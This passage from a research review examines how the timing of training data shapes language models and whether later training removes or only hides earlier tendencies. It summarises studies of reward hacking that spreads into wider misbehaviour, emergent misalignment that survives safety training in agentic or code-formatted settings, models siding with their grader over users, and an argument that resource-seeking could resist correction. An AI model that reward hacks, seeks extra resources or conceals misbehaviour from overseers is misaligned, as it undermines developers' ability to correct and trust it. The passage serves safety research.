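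The best time to start using the safety data depended on how the researchers used and tested the model. When generating text in the usual way, models that started receiving the data at 20% or 60% complied least often with harmful requests, and models that never received it complied most often. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusal, starting at around 20% worked best.

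Starting at the beginning of training worked best when the researchers used the warning tag to steer the output. The model generates ten possible continuations in parallel, and the half most likely to lead to the tag are discarded. Early exposure may have given the model more training in linking the tag with harmful text. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could most easily separate safe from harmful text using the internal activations of models that had the tag from the start. But even with this steering, models that started 20% or 60% of the way through training were the hardest to break with an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply.

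Models that started safety training earlier also got more safety data. The data was mixed into all 600 billion tokens for models that started at the beginning, the last 480 billion for those that started at 20%, and the last 240 billion for those that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing itself must matter, because more safety data did not always make models safer. That does not follow, since there might be a best amount of safety data, just as there might be a best time to introduce it. The experiment also cannot show whether the effects of early safety training would last after it stopped, because the safety data continued to the end in every case.

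*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* offers a clearer reason why it might matter when specialised data is introduced. Its experiments introduced such data after 12 billion to 105 billion tokens of pretraining, and it made up 10% to 80% of the mixture from then on. Models that switched to a mixture of 80% code early in pretraining became the best at code. When the switch came late, a share that large did harm, and smaller shares worked better. This fits the evidence that abrupt changes damage an established network more than gradual ones do.

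### The importance of an example changes during training

Researchers can also estimate how an example's influence on the trained model depends on when the model trained on it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) finds that examples from the very start and near the end of training have the most influence, and those from the middle have the least. The earliest examples lose much of their influence as training continues but still matter when it finishes. Late examples matter because little training follows them. If this holds for large language models, early and late data could both leave a stronger mark than data from the middle, so asking which of the two leaves the stronger mark may be the wrong question.

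When an example has the most influence also depends on what it teaches. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small model of how categories are learned. Removing examples of dogs affected the learning of cats most at around step 6,000. For sparrows, which belong to a different branch of the category tree, the effect peaked at a different time. Similarly, each mode in a linear network is most open to influence while the network is learning it.

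The order of training data can leave a trace in a model even when it has no visible effect on behaviour. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the classifier had not trained on. Further training on one of the earlier sets moved its names to the "most recent" end of the ordering, so the trace mainly reflects when the model was last trained on a name.

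The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes over all six sets shuffled together, so nothing in this training reinforced the old order. The classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the trace survived gradient descent because it did not interfere with the training objective.

### Which results conflict

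Four things can change when researchers move data earlier or later: the order of the texts, the amount of each, whether they come in separate blocks or mixed together, and how recently the model saw the text of interest. The main experiments differ in which of these they hold fixed:

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: two texts swapped | Order, recency | Amount, separate blocks | Safety text last |
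| Tice and colleagues: throughout or at the end | Order, amount, mixing | Recency, roughly | Late before post-training, unclear after |
| Feng and colleagues: extra early exposure | Order, amount, mixing | Recency | Early exposure |
| Feng and colleagues: fixed amount | Order, mixing, recency | Amount | Some early exposure |
| Sam and colleagues: different starts | Order, amount | Mixing, recency | Depended on the test |
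| Harwani and Zheng: English first or second | Order, amount | Mixing and recency in the second half | English first, for English |

In the last row, the models that began with English also saw more of it, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that first experience counts most. The models that began with the other text had better average performance across English and that text. The learning rate was constant after a short warmup, which rules out learning-rate decay as the cause.

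Only two of these comparisons keep the amount of data fixed, and their results can both be true even though they seem to disagree. Lu and colleagues found that safety text lost most of its effect unless it came last, while Feng and colleagues found that models remembered music text for longer when some of it came earlier. Lu and colleagues put the earlier safety text in one block, and the block of web text that followed largely undid its effect. Feng and colleagues mixed the earlier music text into general data, so the model had to learn both at once. They also measured how well models remembered the music text itself, whereas Lu and colleagues measured how well the safety text protected a behaviour that fine-tuning taught later.

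A similar difference may explain why late text had such a large effect in Tice and colleagues' work. Their extra final stage added synthetic text equal to about 0.09% of earlier training, roughly the share at which the effect in the refusal experiments became too small to measure reliably. But the synthetic text described the same choices that the questions later tested. A small amount of late text may teach a model how to act in the situations the text describes without changing how well the model retains something else it learned.

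These results are evidence against the simplest recency view, that whatever a model saw last decides how it behaves. They also don't show that early data has a special influence, because none of the experiments compared giving a model the text of interest only at the start of pretraining with giving it an equal amount only at the end. A direct test would train separate models with the same text placed at the start, in the middle, at the end, or spread evenly throughout, and then give every model the same post-training. It would also need more than one learning-rate schedule, since *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found that the better time for specialised data depended on the learning-rate schedule.

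## Whether later training removes an early tendency or hides it

If the shop's chatbot stops apologising after retraining, the habit may be gone or only hidden. Researchers can't tell which from the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, so they retrain it on the old behaviour, test it in unfamiliar situations or examine its internal workings.

### Tests for a hidden tendency

The most common test is relearning speed, which compares the corrected model with one that never had the old behaviour. If the corrected model needs $n$ steps of training to reach a certain level of that behaviour and the other needs $n_0$, the share of training saved is

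$$\text{savings} = 1-\frac{n}{n_0}$$

Fast relearning might only mean that the behaviour is easy to learn, so the test needs a comparison model that never learned it. With that comparison, the test can find traces that don't show in the model's behaviour. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model with a certain capability to behave like one that had never had it. The trained model still recovered the capability faster than the other model learned it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared several ways of recovering forgotten knowledge and found that only relearning worked reliably.

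However, the result depends on the relearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that examples similar in form to the forgotten material can restore it better than examples on the same topic. A network that has lost plasticity might also relearn slowly even if it retains a strong trace of the material, so slow relearning does not prove that the trace is gone.

Testing a model in situations that the later training did not cover can show that a tendency survives. Failing to find the tendency is only weak evidence that it is gone, because the testers may not have tried the situation that brings it out.

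Inspecting a model's internal activations avoids having to guess which situation would bring out a hidden tendency, but activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. For example, a model that can write a villain's dialogue must represent villainy, even if it never acts like a villain.

### A thin change over an old ability

An early study that combined these methods, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities nearly intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

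Models that had rarely counted "b" before seemed to take this shortcut. They could no longer give the count of "a", but a simple classifier could still read it from their activations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability. Jain and colleagues call the small added change a wrapper.

These models relearned to count "a" in about 3,000 steps. Models with more early practice at "b" needed only 100 to 1,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count "a" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the first group took about 33% fewer steps than it did and the second group at least 78% fewer.

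The researchers then tested small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. The fairest comparison is between models whose fine-tuning cut twists to 12% of stories and a model that had never trained on twists, which also included them in 12%. After 30 steps of training to include twists, the fine-tuned models did so in 56% or 44% of stories, depending on the learning rate used for fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the other model. By 3,000 steps, that model had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

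The fine-tuning used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than the pretraining average, and the higher rate generally altered the old abilities more. The low rates may therefore partly explain why fine-tuning changed those abilities so little.

### Alignment as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) offers a theory of why later corrections might be shallow. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist alignment (training to behave as their developers intend) and that further training easily returns them to their pretrained behaviour.

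The argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. A standard coding method uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a token that the model gives probability $p$. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the code.

Ji and colleagues treat pretraining and alignment as a single task of compressing all the data together. A model of limited size cannot encode everything, so they assume that it learns the exact probabilities of responses only up to a certain length. If the pretraining set has $N_1$ examples and the alignment set $N_2$, the model gives a response the probability

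$$p=\frac{N_1p_1+N_2p_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its frequencies in the two sets. Now add a third dataset, much smaller than either. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the resulting changes in the average code length of a pretraining example and an alignment example. The theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

$$|\Delta_2| \approx \frac{N_1}{N_2}\,|\Delta_1|$$

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The two datasets are like springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

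The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the response probabilities in each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. If $X$ is a response's probability divided by the average, the chance that $X$ exceeds $x$ is $(c/x)^\alpha$ for any $x$ above the minimum $c$. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

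The ratio holds even without the Pareto assumption, but the theorem's claim about direction does not hold. Before the third dataset arrives, the model already gives the first two their shortest possible combined code. Near a minimum, a slight change in the probabilities leaves the total length almost unchanged, so to a first approximation

$$N_1\Delta_1+N_2\Delta_2=0 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_2=-\frac{N_1}{N_2}\,\Delta_1$$

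In the theorem, both datasets become harder to compress, whereas this equation requires one to become easier to compress as the other becomes harder. New data would quickly erode the alignment if they resembled the pretraining text, and would strengthen it just as quickly if they resembled the alignment set. This means a small dataset's influence is easy to change in either direction, which is a weaker conclusion than that models have a built-in tendency to return to their pretraining behavior.

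The argument also doesn't depend on which data came first, because the formula for $p$ includes the sizes of the datasets but not their order. A huge dataset would therefore dominate a small one even if it came last. If early learning is especially hard to change, this theory cannot explain why.

The theory also describes fine-tuning poorly because it ignores the order of the training data. If the shop had 10 million apologetic transcripts and 10,000 without apologies, a chatbot that compressed them all together would apologise in 99.9% of its replies. Real fine-tuning can stop the apologies because the chatbot trains on the small dataset last, by itself.

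### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights on three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and vice versa.

Imitating the earlier copy gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. This is weak evidence of resistance. A later copy had already trained on everything the earlier one had seen, so its loss on the earlier copy's answers would probably be low anyway. None of the copies was trained to imitate the pretrained model itself.

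The second prediction, rebound, is that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first. After a little training on negative reviews, their output became less positive faster, and they ended up writing less positive text than the other models. The decline then levelled off. The pattern was the same when safe and unsafe replies replaced the positive and negative reviews.

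Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more tokens, up to 3 trillion. The TinyLlama result is the closest the experiments come to testing the effect of dataset size. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes models more fragile in general, which could produce the same result without any pull towards the pretraining data.

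A simple pull also cannot explain why the more heavily trained models ended up with lower scores. Once such a model's score had fallen to that of a less trained one, the pull on both should have been equal, and their scores should have followed the same course from there. The extra training must have changed something that the score did not measure.

### A pull in either direction

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest that the missing factor is how narrow a model's range of answers has become. Suppose a model gives an aligned reply with probability $A$. Let $c_+$ measure how concentrated its next-token choices are when the reply is aligned, and $c_-$ when it is not. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, equal to 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. In the simplest version of their theory, where training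 on one token does not affect the others, the push away from the model's current behaviour is

$$R=-A\,c_+ + (1-A)\,c_-$$

Suppose a model is aligned 90% of the time and its other replies are varied, with $c_-=0.1$. If its aligned replies all begin with the same word, then $R=-0.89$. If they begin with ten different words equally often, $R$ is only $-0.08$. Training on many similar examples could therefore make a model's good behaviour both more frequent and easier to reverse.

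Fine-tuning also adds a term that depends on the new data, and this term cancels the push if a model trains on its own typical output. $R$ does not refer to pretraining, so a model that misbehaves 90% of the time in a narrow way gets an equally strong push towards good behaviour. Ji and colleagues found rebound in both directions, including when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

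Huang and colleagues also found that after other training weakened models' alignment, the models regained it faster than they had first acquired it. Their alignment training came after pretraining, so fast relearning suggests that a model had learned something before, but it is weak evidence that the model learned it early.

Some newer evidence suggests a pull towards pretrained behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions and found that some examples moved the models closer to their pretrained versions than others did. In the last layer, these examples' gradients also pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, but the correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41, and there was no such effect in the middle layers.

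### Misbehaviour outside the training situations

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reward hack, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to misbehave more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent instead of just answering questions.

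The safety training had apparently changed what the models did in conversation but left much of their other behaviour unchanged. The linear networks similarly kept old structure wherever the later data did not rule it out. However, the models learned the misbehaviour after pretraining, so it was not an early tendency. The experiment shows that later training can hide a tendency, but it is not evidence that early tendencies are especially easy to hide.

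Dubiński and colleagues tested a smaller case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% or less. When the questions were formatted like the original coding tasks, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never been trained on insecure code.

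Only a little of the bad behaviour survived when the good examples came last, but far more survived when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data. Models trained on mixtures with 20% and 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to 22% and 25% of the questions in the coding format, respectively, although they looked almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions. Mixing may have taught the models to behave differently in the two settings, whereas a later block of good examples weakened the bad behaviour in both.

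### Reversal with few examples

The strongest evidence that a few examples can reverse an acquired tendency comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code, and after 35 updates on four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same number of updates on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

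The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly above normal levels after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code that triggered it. Wang and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other kinds of misalignment.

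To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

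Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn such characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad examples makes one of them more active. That would explain why the tendency was so easy to create and to reverse, since neither change required the model to learn anything new. It would also mean that the correction left the character in place, so what the model learned early survived as a capacity that later training can strengthen or weaken.

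Signs of misalignment can also appear in a model's internal features before they appear in its behaviour. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and their fine-tuning was brief. They note that longer training might change a model's internal features enough to require different tools.

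### A belief that did not guide later learning

A newly taught belief can pass behavioural tests without replacing an older association. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even in debate and when prompts challenged this view, and its answers to related questions were consistent with it.

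The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reward hack. If the model had truly learned that hacking was acceptable, being trained to hack should not have made it behave badly in other ways. Telling a model in its prompt that hacking was acceptable prevented this wider misbehavior, but training on the documents did not. Models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models without that training, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

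In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did work as intended, and models that later learned to hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. They also suggest that the documents meant to weaken that old link may have strengthened it. If so, the link might have persisted mainly because the new training reinforced it, rather than because it was old.

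### Knowledge that a model never learned

The most direct way to tell whether later training removes something is to compare a corrected model with one that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to potentially dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9% of the documents, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They also used established methods to suppress the same knowledge in the unfiltered model after pretraining.

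The filtered and suppressed models performed about equally well on ordinary tests but differed after further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the suppressed models. Even training on unrelated text undid the suppression, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing subject. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes from models' internal activations that attempts to remove knowledge may suppress it more than erase it.

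These results are good evidence that current methods hide knowledge more than they erase it. They do not show that early knowledge is harder to erase than late knowledge, because the filter removed the material from all of training. The filtered models' resistance also has limits. The retraining used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and the models could still use the missing facts when given them in a prompt.

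O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the same approach would work for tendencies. Filtering out toxic text, for example, has sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. They suggest that models learn precise knowledge from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests doesn't require such knowledge and can emerge without those documents. The relearning test is also limited, because if a tendency appears throughout most of the pretraining data, researchers can't easily train a comparable model that never acquired it, so they have no baseline for measuring its return.

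## Whether a tendency shared by many tasks would be hardest to remove

Developers can filter a particular subject out of pretraining data, but not a tendency that helps a model with almost everything it learns to do. If they don't want that tendency, they have to train it away afterwards, and there is a plausible argument that it would be harder to remove than anything else the model has learned.

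### The argument

Take an agent trained by reinforcement learning on coding, research and bookkeeping. On many of its tasks it would score higher if it obtained more computing time, gained access to more files or worked out how its answers would be graded. Each of these is a shared tendency, a behaviour that lowers the loss or raises the reward on many tasks at once. The argument has five steps:

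1. Every task that rewards a shared tendency pushes the network's weights the same way, while a trick that helps on one task gets only an occasional push.
2. The network therefore learns the shared tendency first.
3. What the network learns later builds on it.
4. Removing it would then raise the loss on many tasks at once.
5. So it persists through later training, even if developers don't want it.

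A tendency to seek resources could be harmless on every training task and become dangerous only when the agent has access to more resources. A developer who then trained against the tendency would have a small set of corrections to counteract all the tasks that had rewarded it.

The parts of this argument come from different writers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues for a version of the first step, that training updates general heuristics more than narrow ones because the general ones apply more widely. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes a scenario in which features learned early "screen off" other ways of doing the same job, so the order of learning affects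 the final model.

That last post also describes the opposite possibility, low path dependence, in which training reaches much the same result by any route. A related talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers the two cases separately because researchers understand so little about which solutions training favours. With low path dependence, a shared tendency might still be hard to remove, but only because the data keep favouring it, so preventing the network from learning it early would not help.

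### Do shared tendencies get the strongest push?

A network would learn a widely shared tendency first partly because training averages over tasks. Suppose a network trains equally on 1,000 tasks, and each task pushes one shared feature with strength 1 and one private feature with strength 10. Averaged over all the tasks, the push on the shared feature is 1, but the push on each private feature is only 0.01. The shared feature therefore starts out growing 100 times as fast, although it matters less to each task. Similarly, linear networks first learn the modes that capture widely shared structure, because those modes are stronger.

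This assumes that all the tasks strengthen the same feature. Asking for more computing time in a coding task and asking for more files in a bookkeeping task might both count as seeking resources, but a network could learn them as two unrelated habits. The size of the advantage depends on how much training on one task carries over to the other.

*Physics of RL* builds a toy model around this question. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how the task is graded and those that don't. Both approaches can improve with practice until they earn full reward, and practice in one environment also has some effect in others. If each environment passes on a fraction $c$ of its effect to every other, and these effects simply add up, then training on $N$ environments multiplies the speed of learning by

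$$1+(N-1)\,c$$

If each of 100 environments gets as much training as a single environment would, a general approach with $c=0.1$ learns 10.9 times as fast as it would in one environment, while a specialised approach with $c=0.001$ learns only 1.1 times as fast. If the total amount of training is fixed instead, each environment gets a hundredth of it, and the two speeds fall to 0.109 and 0.011 times the single-environment speed. More variety then slows both approaches, but it slows the specialised one about ten times as much.

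In the post's simulations, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to prevail over specialised skills, even when it was rare at first. This held if reasoning about the grader initially gave better results on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as the specialised skills did. Neither condition is guaranteed. One commenter objected that reasoning about the grader might be useless without the specialised skill, so a network would do better to develop the skill alone. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic works across many environments too, so a skill isn't suspicious just because it is general.

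*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops this line of work by introducing a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This supports the first step, but it concerns how a model acquires a trait. A trait that spread quickly through varied training could still disappear quickly once training penalised it.

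### Strong does not always mean early

Tests for reward-seeking in real language models have given mixed results. Højmark and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Using the same approach on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) found no such effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but we can't tell from these two results alone which difference between the models was responsible.

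Even the positive result counts against the second step, because o3's preference for the grader grew during reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A model can't reason about its grader until it understands something about grading, so a sophisticated tendency may develop late even if it helps on many tasks. A network is more likely to learn simple tendencies first, such as the grammar and common word patterns that help it predict almost any text.

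A model also has to try a behaviour before reinforcement learning can reward it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration therefore determines which motives the reward evaluates. Many current models probably finish training without finding some loopholes that would have been rewarded, as *The behavioral selection model* also suggests. So how often a tendency would be rewarded is a poor guide to when a model will learn it.

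### How an early feature keeps others out

There is better evidence that a feature learned early can stop a network from learning alternatives. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) call this gradient starvation, in a paper of that name. As with warm starts, the error signal shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the correct one of two labels leads by $z$ points, the signal is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

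Before the network has learned anything, $z$ is 0 and the signal is 0.5. If one easy feature then gives the correct label a lead of 5, the signal falls to about 0.007. The network now learns any other feature about 75 times more slowly, however informative it is. The researchers proposed penalising large output scores, which keeps the lead from growing until the signal disappears.

This is good evidence that an early feature can keep others from being learned, but weak evidence that the early feature is hard to remove, because starvation lasts only while that feature gives the right answers. If new data make it wrong by the same 5 points, the signal jumps from 0.007 to 0.993, and the other features get a strong gradient, provided they help with the new data.

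Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the probabilities of those two actions, and $A$ for the amount by which their reward exceeds the current average. Each action's score rises in proportion to how often the model chooses it, which gives

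$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=A\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

If the model starts out choosing the first action more often than the second, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing, even though both actions earn the same reward. The effect weakens as the model stops choosing the poor third action, because $A$ then approaches zero. With small random batches, even two actions that start out equally likely can become unequally likely, depending on which the model happens to try first.

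The outcome changes when the rewards differ. Geodesic also modelled a choice between doing a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, and exploiting a loophole, for a reward of 1. If the loophole was rare at the start, the model learned honest behaviour first, but with enough further training it switched to the loophole. In this toy model, an early advantage lasts only when the alternatives earn the same reward. This suggests that early honesty may not survive a faulty reward, but also that an early bad habit should give way to a better-rewarded one, provided the model still sometimes tries the better one.

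### Early words and late words

Psychologists have long studied the third step, that later learning builds on earlier learning. People recognise and name words that they learned as young children faster than words they learned later. Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph (2000) reproduced this effect in small neural networks in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Adult Lexical Processing*. They trained the networks on one set of patterns, then added a second set while continuing to train on the first, and the early patterns kept an advantage.

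Part of the explanation is the type of unit they used, whose output $a$ ranges from 0 to 1. The gradient for the weights leading into such a unit contains the factor $a(1-a)$. This factor is about 0.25 for an untrained unit with an output near 0.5, but only about 0.05 once training has moved the output to 0.95. Early patterns therefore shape the network more than later ones, which are learned after the units have become harder to change. The network also separated the late patterns from one another less clearly.

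Early learning hinders later learning unless the two share a structure, in which case it helps. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006) found that learning something early is a bigger advantage when the output is harder to predict from the input. A child who has learned to read many English words aloud can apply the same rules to a new one, but knowing the names of many animals is little help in naming another.

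These experiments are close to the third step, and they show an advantage for whatever comes first. They are weaker evidence about removal, because the early patterns stayed in the training data throughout and nothing in the later data contradicted them. Ellis and Lambon Ralph also studied how often each pattern appeared, and found that frequent practice can compensate for a late start. A language model's early tendency would count as fixed by its age only if it survived after examples of it had left the training data and later data contradicted it.

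The course of training does not always affect which features a network learns. *Same features, different encodings* compares networks that learned three simple tasks steadily with networks that learned them through grokking. Both groups learned the same features but encoded them differently.

### Broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow

Work on emergent misalignment comes closest to directly comparing general and specific tendencies. A chatbot fine-tuned on bad medical advice might learn only to give bad medical advice, or it might become malicious in general. Both would fit the training data, but models often learn the general tendency. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this across three model families, including in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* found that training a model to stop refusing requests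 in one area could also make it misbehave in others.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the general version of misalignment rather than the narrow one. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution fitted the bad advice better than this narrow one for a change of the same size, and its fit worsened less when they disturbed it. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment.

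This is the strongest evidence that a broad tendency can be more stable than a narrow one that does the same job. "Stable" here means that the model keeps fitting the bad advice when its weights change slightly. The tendency could still be easy to remove by training on good advice, because that training changes which weights fit best. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reversed most of their model's broad misalignment with only 35 small updates.

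The tendency's breadth may even have made it easier to remove, since unrelated health advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers almost as much as secure code did. When many tasks share one tendency, correcting it on any of them could weaken it everywhere, whereas a developer facing a hundred separate bad habits might have to correct each one. Soligo and colleagues' result doesn't show how much depends on what the model learned first either, since the pretrained model already had the general feature and the narrow solution had to be built during fine-tuning.

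### Reversing a strong mode

A linear network offers a way to test the fifth step on paper. In a network with one pathway of two layers, the strength $K$ of a mode grows according to the equation used earlier:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=2K(S-K)$$

Now suppose that the network has fully learned the mode, and new data arrive in which the input pattern no longer predicts the output pattern at all. The target $S$ drops to zero, and the equation becomes

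$$\frac{dK}{dt}=-2K^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{K(t)}=\frac{1}{K(0)}+2t$$

A mode of strength 10 falls to 1 after 0.45 units of time. A mode of strength 2, which the network learned later, takes 2.25 units to fall by the same proportion, to 0.2. The stronger mode takes a fifth of the time because it now causes a larger error and because the large weights in each layer increase the gradient to the other. Those same large weights made the mode grow quickly when the network first learned it.

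More depth widens the gap between how fast strong and weak modes decay. With a single layer, both decay at the same relative rate, but with four layers the strong mode loses nine-tenths of its strength about 11 times as fast as the weak one. So although depth preserves an early division of labour between two pathways, it speeds up the removal of a strong mode that the data contradict.

The last traces behave differently:

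| Starting strength | Time to lose nine-tenths | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.95 | 49.95 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 49.75 |

As the mode shrinks, the weights its gradient passes through shrink too, so the shrinking slows. The strong mode took 0.46 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 9, but it takes more than 100 times as long to shrink back to 0.01. By then its original strength has little effect, and both modes are shrinking almost together.

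Those traces make relearning faster. If the old data return when the strong mode has fallen to 1, it grows back to 9 in 0.22 units, a saving of 52% over the original time on the relearning test. The saving is 25% if the corrections continue until the mode has fallen to 0.1. For the weaker mode, the saving is 41% when it grows back from a tenth to nine-tenths of its strength. The strong mode therefore disappears and returns faster than the weaker one, so judging removal by how fast a behaviour disappears can be misleading.

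The slow fading depends on the two layers having equal weights. In some calculations in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, the layers start unequal, and the squares of their weights always differ by 1. The larger weight then never shrinks below 1, so it keeps passing on a gradient. The strong mode still loses nine-tenths of its strength in about 0.43 units, but it reaches 0.01 after about 4.6 units instead of 50. The faster removal of strong modes is therefore the more robust of the two conclusions.

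The calculation shows that strength and early learning don't by themselves make something hard to remove, so any resistance must have another cause. It doesn't prove that a language model would lose its strongest tendencies first, because real networks have nonlinear units and overlapping features, and a habit such as seeking resources may not correspond to one mode.

### When other tasks still reward the tendency

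The calculation assumed that all the new data contradict the mode. According to the fourth step of the argument, this won't happen with a shared tendency, because many tasks still depend on it. Suppose a fifth of the examples now require a strength of 0, the rest still require 10, and the network can't tell the two kinds apart. The mode then settles at the average, 8. It would settle there even if the network had learned it late or had not learned it at all before, so its persistence doesn't depend on how early it was learned.

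If something in the input does mark the corrected examples, the network has another option. It can keep the tendency and learn an exception. Let the shared mode contribute $K$ to the output, and let the marker subtract $E$, so that the output on corrected examples is $K-E$ and should be zero. In a two-layer network, their strengths change at the rates

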